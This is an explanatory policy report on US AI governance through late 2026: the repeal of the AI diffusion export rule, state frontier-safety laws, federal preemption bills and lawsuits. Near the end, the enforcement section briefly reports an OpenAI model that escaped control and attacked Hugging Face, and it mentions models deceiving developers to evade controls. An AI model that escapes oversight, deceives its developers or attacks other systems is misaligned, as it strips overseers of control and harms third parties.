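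Data-centre companies that met strict security standards could also apply for general approval. "National" approval let a company from almost any country outside the embargoed group build in specified places. MeriTalk puts the limit at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the national cap. "Universal" approval, for companies from the United States and some allied countries, let them build almost anywhere, but limited how they spread their chips:

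- at least 75% had to stay in the United States and allied countries;
- no more than 7% could go to any other single country;
- American companies had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

An American company with a million controlled chips could therefore have placed up to 250,000 of them in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. It would have needed at least four countries to use the whole allowance.

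### The first control on model weights

The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights gets the model without needing the chips used to train it, so controlling chips alone does not prevent access to the model.

BIS required a licence to export a model's weights to many countries if training the model had taken at least $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 reporting requirement. BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were less powerful than the best open ones, since a foreign buyer could download something better for free. Companies based in the United States and allied countries could still move weights to their data centres in most of the world if they stored them securely. The rule also covered some weights that foreign developers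 produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

### Opponents and defenders

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day BIS announced it. Its vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, said officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and argued that controlling widely available technology would weaken America's position without making the country safer. Oracle warned that the rule would give much of the world's cloud market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft was less critical. Its president, Brad Smith, supported security standards for data centres, but in February 2025 he asked the new administration to remove the caps on the middle group, arguing that customers who could not count on American supplies would look to China.

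These companies had a lot of sales at stake. For the cloud companies, the limits on where they could build were a burden, but the universal approval would have given them an advantage over foreign competitors subject to a national cap.

Governments objected to the ranking as well as the numbers. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits and was no security risk. The Indian think tank IDSA, in *Computational Resource Control*, pointed out that the method behind the national allocations was unclear and that countries like India would have to align their export policies with Washington's to get more computing power.

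*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the rule "sweeping" and "interventionist" because it regulated where buyers installed chips and how they secured them, as well as who could buy them.

Anthropic defended the rule in a submission to the government, arguing that it would keep China from getting powerful AI infrastructure and let the United States set standards for the technology. Anthropic had the same commercial interest in this rule as in the China controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended a narrower version that would keep something like the caps for countries able to leapfrog the United States, which it identified as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and make small orders easy everywhere.

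The two sides disagreed about what a country would do once it reached its cap. If it could buy Chinese chips instead, the United States would lose the sale and the influence that came with it. Huawei's output was only a small fraction of Nvidia's in 2025, so few countries could have switched quickly. Most countries in the middle group also had no plans for anything close to 50,000 H100s, though the paperwork and second-class status applied to all of them. The caps mattered most to a few places with very large projects, such as the Gulf states and Malaysia, and CNAS's proposal would have focused on the Gulf.

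### The announcement of May 2025

By early May the administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). On 13 May the Commerce Department announced the rescission in a press release and told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The research firm Kharon also reports that the department complained the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

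BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* summarises:

- **Chinese chips.** Companies that used advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend range, risked breaking US export rules, because the manufacturers had probably used American technology without a licence.
- **Training models for China.** Supplying chips or computing power could require a licence if the supplier knew that a Chinese customer would use it to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS could also put a foreign company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, without proving an export violation.
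- **Diversion.** BIS listed warning signs that a buyer might be passing chips on, and checks that sellers should make.

Like the diffusion rule, the guidance addressed smuggling and Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad. But it set no limit on the number of chips a friendly country could buy and no general control on model weights. Suppliers now had to work out what their customers were doing, without the caps on chip purchases that would have limited the damage from a wrong guess.

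### Deals with single countries

Trump was in the Gulf with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other executives the week the rule was to take effect. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth of them, about 100,000 a year, would go to the Emirati company G42, and most of the rest to American companies building in the country. Even if the chips were only as fast as H100s, one year of G42's share would have been twice the diffusion rule's basic cap for the whole country over three years.

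The licences that followed were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A GB300 is at least as fast as a B200, so 35,000 of them have a combined TPP of at least 1.26 billion, about 1.6 times the basic cap.

The United States could bargain over these sales because an earlier rule, from October 2023, required licences for chip exports to the Gulf states. It had no such leverage over India or Malaysia once BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. The Gulf deals continued the policy of exchanging chips for security promises, but officials negotiated each one separately. Other countries that wanted the same terms had no published standard to meet, and Congress had no set limit to judge a deal against.

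### Eighteen months on the books

The diffusion rule had legally taken effect on 13 January 2025, with only the duty to comply postponed until May. Its text therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after the announcement, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations outside China. The diffusion rule moved that requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, companies could not tell whether the older one still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, more than a year later.

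Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send each new rule to both chambers and the head of the GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures that make it easier to pass a resolution cancelling the rule. On 12 May 2026 the GAO decided that the refusal to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

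Commerce objected that the press release only began a process that would end in a formal repeal, and that the instruction to staff was an ordinary enforcement decision. The GAO agreed that the planned repeal was unfinished, but treated the refusal to enforce as a separate decision that was already final, since no consultation or later step would revisit it.

The GAO distinguished between delaying penalties and removing a duty. In 2024 it had found that the Education Department did not need to submit a policy that temporarily spared student borrowers the penalties for missed payments, because the borrowers still owed the money. Commerce, by contrast, had suspended the diffusion rule's licensing and reporting requirements for everyone. It had also told the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact" on the market, which undercut its claim that the decision was an internal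 matter.

The decision meant that the diffusion rule was still law and that the policy of not enforcing it had not validly taken effect. The law firm Pillsbury gave companies the same interpretation. But Holland & Knight (2026) expected little practical effect, because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. Congress could not easily do so either, because Trump could have vetoed a resolution cancelling the non-enforcement policy. An exporter who ignored the rule was technically breaking it, though a prosecutor would have struggled to punish a company for relying on the government's announcement.

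### The abandoned draft and the rule of November 2026

BIS was slow to produce the replacement it had promised. Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) that BIS sent the White House a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. According to the official description, BIS meant to repeal "portions" of the diffusion rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. BIS never published the draft or explained the withdrawal.

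BIS finally repealed the diffusion rule as part of a rule on another subject, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November and confirms that the government never enforced the diffusion rule. A separate announcement, BIS (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal over Huang.

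The new rule mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. BIS has held since 2009 that renting out computing power is generally not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule mostly keeps that position and regulates the chips instead. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 758 H100s, less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let a middle-group buyer import without a licence. Existing data centres above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, are exempt.

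BIS also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS can add countries to the list, but the rule has no national caps.

Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), an investment newsletter that supports the repeal, describes the deletions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also identifies two parts that BIS kept.

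| Part of the diffusion rule | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement | Removed; licences still needed for the countries covered before 2025, plus the five new ones |
| National caps and the exception for small orders | Removed |
| Licence-free sales to 18 allies | Exception removed, since those sales no longer need one |
| Control on model weights | Removed |
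| Exception for chip design and manufacturing | Kept |
| Control on foreign-made chips using American technology | Still covers shipments to any destination, where a licence requirement applies |

The US government can still restrict models under export law, even though the weights control was removed. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. But developers now have no standing rule they can check in advance to see which weights need a licence.

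As of early December 2026, the diffusion rule is *dropped*. BIS kept two of its technical provisions and is still concerned about diversion, but the worldwide system of country groups, caps and controls on model weights never operated and no longer exists.

### Why it fell

The diffusion rule had little legal protection because the 2018 statute authorised such a rule but did not require one. It was also an easy target because the officials who wrote it had only a week left in office and Trump's advisers had no part in it. BIS published another chip rule the next day, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes as a supplement to the diffusion rule. This foundry rule requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they have good evidence otherwise. The Trump administration kept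 the foundry rule and tightened it in November 2026, so a late rule could evidently survive if the new officials wanted it.

The foundry rule also took effect earlier. Factories had to begin following it on 31 January 2025, while exporters had until May to follow the diffusion rule. No company had received a licence under the diffusion rule's caps, so none would lose one if the rule was repealed. The parts BIS kept fit this explanation. For example, the manufacturing exception built on a temporary licence that companies had been using since 2023. Repeal was easier because companies had not yet started complying, but that does not explain why the administration wanted it.

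Industry opposition was part of that reason, but it did not always succeed. A month before rescinding the diffusion rule, the administration restricted Nvidia's H20 sales to China. Nvidia had more success against the diffusion rule, perhaps because it wanted to sell to friendly countries and the administration wanted that too. The November 2026 rule again imposes costs on chip sellers and data centres, but it exempts American companies in the five new countries, including the cloud companies that had fought the caps.

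The administration said it rescinded the rule because it harmed relations with allies, and allies had protested. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Trump had announced tariffs on most of the same countries in April 2025, and his officials later singled out Singapore and Thailand, a treaty ally, for new chip controls. Lost sales probably mattered more, since the rule capped purchases by most of the world while the administration wanted the world to use American AI.

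Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (January 2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. The prediction was right about China's access to chips through other countries, which BIS was still trying to block in November 2026. But the officials could share those concerns without adopting Biden's approach. By August 2026 they had licensed ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, mostly for use outside mainland China. Each allowance was twice the basic cap that the diffusion rule had set for India.

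## State AI laws and the attempts to override them

The Commerce Department stopped applying the AI diffusion rule by issuing a press release, but no federal official can do that to a state statute. Between May 2025 and December 2026, members of Congress, the White House, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) all tried other ways to stop states from regulating AI. None had overturned a state AI law by early December 2026, and states kept passing new ones. But Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law before any company had to comply with it.

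### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is home to most of the leading American AI companies, and its legislature passed the first state bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

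Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Legislators used the group's report when they drafted a successor, SB 53, according to a 2025 committee analysis by the California State Assembly. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first law in the country to regulate frontier developers.

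SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's requirements for a written safety plan and incident reports, its protection for employees who report dangers, and its plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Companies had first promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit. The law made them mandatory but let each company decide most of the content.

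### New York and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature first passed it in June 2025. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, and the legislature passed the amendments in early 2026. The amended act closely follows California's SB 53, but it has a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

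Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment based on characteristics such as race or sex. The replacement law, SB 26-189, still covers these decisions but requires much less.

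| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Colorado SB 26-189, replacing the 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with over $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds | Developers and users of systems that materially influence important decisions about people; no computing threshold |
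| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Developers document their systems; businesses notify the people affected |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | The 2024 act gave companies 90 days to report discrimination they discovered |
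| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $20,000 per violation, under consumer protection law |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois passed a frontier safety law of its own, SB 315, in 2026.

### Two failed attempts in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but everything in it had to affect the federal budget. Senators therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants, so that states regulating AI would lose money.

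Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed to a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of the moratorium, including its main champion, Ted Cruz of Texas, voted for removal once they knew they had lost.

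Trump and Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but they gave up in early December. Some Republicans had wanted to let states keep laws protecting children or preventing fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The article also reports that Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by technology investors, planned to spend millions opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act.

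### The executive order of December 2025

Trump turned to his own powers on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. It gave several parts of the government a role:

- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department was to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws.
- **Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to whatever remained of their federal broadband grants after they had paid for building networks. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
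- **Agency action.** The FTC was to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state rules that make AI models alter truthful answers. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard.
- **Legislation.** White House advisers were to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.

The Commerce Department was to identify onerous state AI laws by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

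The order promised exemptions for state laws on child safety, data centres, and states' own purchase and use of AI. But those exemptions apply only to the law that the advisers were to draft, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

An executive order cannot itself void a state law, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives priority over state law only to the Constitution, treaties and laws made under the Constitution. A federal agency's regulations can override state law only if Congress has given the agency power to regulate that subject, and Congress has not passed a general AI law that does so. Four days after the order, Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban states from regulating AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC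 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The order therefore depends on courts, grants and agencies, and each route has a weakness. The task force could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farms in other states. Congress set the terms of the broadband grants in 2021, so a state could argue that the executive branch has no power to add to them. The threat of losing money could still influence a legislature that doesn't want to wait years for a judgment.

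The FTC took until 1 July 2026 to propose its policy statement, in a 2-0 vote. It argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law. A policy statement is also not binding like a regulation, so the theory would have no legal effect unless a court accepted it. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, points out that Colorado had already repealed the law at the centre of the proposal. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

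### The lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the state's AI Act was due to take effect. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists claims under four parts of the Constitution: freedom of speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the act would make developers build Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice into their models. It also attacked an exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, which it said wrote discrimination into the law.

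The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI bias law on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law* (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. The department relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets it join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public, so it could have joined without the December order.

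Its main argument was that the act itself caused discrimination, because a company liable for unequal results would have to monitor outcomes by race and sex and adjust its system until the differences disappeared. The same reasoning applies to federal employment law outside AI. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read that law as forbidding some hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage a racial group, so employers who want to comply also have reason to monitor outcomes. Colorado could point to this history, although the Trump administration opposes that part of federal law too.

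No judge has ruled on these arguments. Three days after the department joined, the court approved an agreement that postponed the dispute:

1. Colorado's attorney general finishes writing the rules that put the law into effect.
2. xAI has 28 days from then to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues.
3. The court rules on that request.
4. The attorney general can act only on violations that occur more than 14 days after the ruling.

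Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes this as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, but the court's order is worded more broadly. It bars the attorney general from acting on violations of the law without limiting this to xAI, so other companies could claim the same protection. It also permanently bars the attorney general from pursuing violations committed before the cut-off date.

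The order also covers any replacement that Colorado passed in the same legislative session, so it applies to SB 26-189, which became law 17 days later. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state published draft rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. By mid-November, xAI had not filed its request. Even if Colorado had adopted final rules on 1 December, xAI could have waited until 29 December to file, and the judge would then have needed time to decide. The new law will therefore almost certainly take effect on 1 January 2027 with the attorney general still unable to enforce it.

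xAI also sued Minnesota in July 2026, over a ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. The law sets a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that it restricts speech too broadly, and the Justice Department filed in support, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports.

The Minnesota court refused to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI sued nearly three months after the governor signed the law and asked for an emergency order only three days before the law took effect. The judge took the delay as a sign that the harm was not urgent. He also found on 4 September that xAI would not suffer irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not consider whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day.

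The task force has helped delay enforcement in Colorado, with the state's consent, but has not won a ruling against any state. In Minnesota, the attorney general fought the request, and the state's law took effect on schedule.

### Changes made by the states themselves

Colorado's legislature did more to weaken the state's 2024 AI act than any federal official did. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before its start date of 1 February 2026. They could not agree on a revision, so in August 2025 they moved the date to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which moved the date to 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026).

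Accounts differ on how much of the 2024 act the new law keeps. Broadband Breakfast calls the new law "notice-based" and quotes EPIC's complaint that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Mills writes that businesses must still run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems, as the 2024 act required. Broadband Breakfast's account is more likely to be right, because EPIC had studied the change closely enough to object to it, and Mills gives the wrong original start date for the 2024 act.

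Federal pressure may have affected the final vote, since the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit 20 days before Polis signed. But the first delay came four months before Trump's December order, just after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and technology companies and the governor had wanted changes from the beginning. The lawsuit probably increased the pressure to finish a rewrite that was already likely.

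New York's governor similarly weakened the RAISE Act by agreeing to sign it only if legislators lowered the penalties and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. California postponed SB 942, its law on labelling AI-generated content, from January to August 2026.

A state that weakens its own AI law can later restore it, though for a company the effect may look much the same as if Congress had overridden the law. Colorado's next legislature could restore the testing requirements by an ordinary vote, but if Congress preempted them, Colorado would have to wait for Congress to act or for the preemption to expire.

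The December order did not stop other states from passing AI laws. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in May 2026, though technology companies had asked him to veto it. Since 1 October, Connecticut employers have had to disclose whether AI contributed to the layoffs they report to the state, according to Mills. Mills also reports that California passed SB 813, becoming the first state to certify independent organisations to check companies' safety claims.

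As of early December 2026, Colorado's AI Act is *narrowed* because it still covers the same kinds of decision but requires less of companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act came after the reversals of January 2025, so they are additions to state policy rather than measures that survived them. The states' power to pass such laws is *kept*.

### The bills of 2026

After two defeats, supporters of preemption needed Democratic votes. On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which EPIC dismissed the same day as offering little protection. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan then offered Democrats federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state laws.

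A 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act was released on 4 June. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that the draft would turn the main requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 into national law, which state attorneys general would help enforce. In return, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. This would displace a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, as well as part of the state's labelling law.

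The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was wary of strict requirements on companies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but concluded that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

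The sponsors responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty, each adding to the one before:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A *large* developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit.
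- A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The FRONTIER Act would go further than SB 53. The main duties in California's law apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, while the FRONTIER Act would also cover a developer that spends billions before it has much revenue. The licensed organisations would also judge whether a company's framework is adequate, whereas under SB 53 the main question is whether the company follows the framework it wrote.

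*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as New York does, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as California does. The bill's penalties run to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No other federal official could restrict a model on that ground. If this had been law in early 2026, the administration would have had to follow the bill's procedure, with written reasons and a hearing, before restricting Anthropic's Mythos as an imminent catastrophic risk.

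The preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force. SB 53's whistleblower protection falls outside the three areas and would probably survive.

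| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would leave alone | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Laws on the use of AI; general laws on civil rights, privacy and copyright; product liability claims | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers in the three subjects | General laws; rules for businesses that use AI; protection of children; state purchasing | No expiry date |
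| Revision outlined in November 2026 | Laws less protective than the bill | Laws more protective than the bill | Full text not yet published |

Narrowing the clause won some support. The advocacy group Public Knowledge now backs the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The July bill would preempt state law on a narrower range of subjects than the June draft, but the preemption would be permanent.

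State attorneys general could also enforce the FRONTIER Act, but a state's case would have to stop if the federal attorney general sued the company over the same violation. A federal attorney general who wanted a mild settlement could therefore block a tougher state case by suing first.

On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force. Many federal environmental and employment laws work this way. The hard part is deciding which law is stricter. New York's 72-hour deadline is tougher than California's 15 days, but if a state required more detailed reports from fewer companies, a court might have to decide whether that law protects people more or less than the federal one.

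The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in the autumn, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Like the bill on CAISI, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws that companies already have to follow. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change that plan at any time, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

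In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had committed to publishing these assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model. Breaking a voluntary commitment like this was once only embarrassing, but under SB 53 it can lead to a fine, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

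California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August into the OpenAI model that had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face. He subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

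Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and its safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A state can make both claims under general laws much older than AI. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would not override such laws, so Congress could override most of SB 53 without ending this kind of lawsuit.

SB 53's reporting rules fit the Hugging Face incident badly. They require a developer to report a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and an attack on another company's computers may injure nobody. A developer might still have to report such an attack under another part of the law's definition of a reportable incident, for example if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, and Mills expects these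 to include wider reporting of "loss-of-control incidents". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's decisions about how to apply SB 53 will affect AI governance well outside the state.

### One national standard or many state laws

Supporters of a single standard argue that companies cannot sensibly build AI to suit 50 legislatures, and Obernolte wants to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions, so the figure is mostly a forecast of economic growth rather than a measure of what state laws cost.

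CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, about one in nine, became law. The number of bills therefore makes the patchwork of state laws look much larger than it is, though 131 laws in a year is still a lot for a small company to follow.

A better argument for federal control applies to frontier safety in particular. A catastrophe would not stop at a state border, and federal agencies have classified information and testing expertise that no state can match. Yet this is the area where state laws differ least. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a developer can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. Businesses that use AI in hiring or lending face more varied rules, but the FRONTIER Act would leave those rules to the states.

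EPIC and other defenders of state laws argue that preemption would remove protections people already have and replace them with federal ones that may be weaker. Congress has debated AI safety since 2023 without passing a general law, while states have passed several and revised them as problems appeared. Sponsors of the federal bills took much of their content from state laws, which supports this argument. But Colorado also spent two years unable to settle what its law should require.

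Companies have disagreed with each other from the start, and some have changed sides. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and said the federal government should handle frontier safety. Anthropic gave the bill qualified support after legislators amended it, and endorsed SB 53 a year later. Elon Musk publicly supported SB 1047, but his company xAI later sued California over its training-data law and also challenged laws in Colorado and Minnesota. None of the three laws concerns catastrophic risk. Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 in 2025 but was asking the new Congress for AI safety standards in November 2026.

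By 2026, many developers accepted some regulation of frontier models, as long as it was federal and replaced state rules. Floor preemption would impose federal duties on them without giving them a single set of rules. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill, and the November revision offers it less. Industry groups may therefore oppose that version, and without their support the bill could fail, since it needs Republican votes and Trump's signature. In that case, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force unchanged.

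## International scientific assessment of AI

The federal government has struggled to stop states from acting on AI, and it has even less control over what other governments do together. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared summary of the science, now called the International AI Safety Report. The United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 the United States declined to back the latest edition of the report and voted against appointing the panel's members, but both projects continued without US support.

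### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The report summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can reduce them. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a process with three stages:

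1. A team of more than 30 writers drafts the chapters, and outside specialists review them.
2. The combined draft goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate.
3. The writers consider the comments and make the changes they think appropriate.

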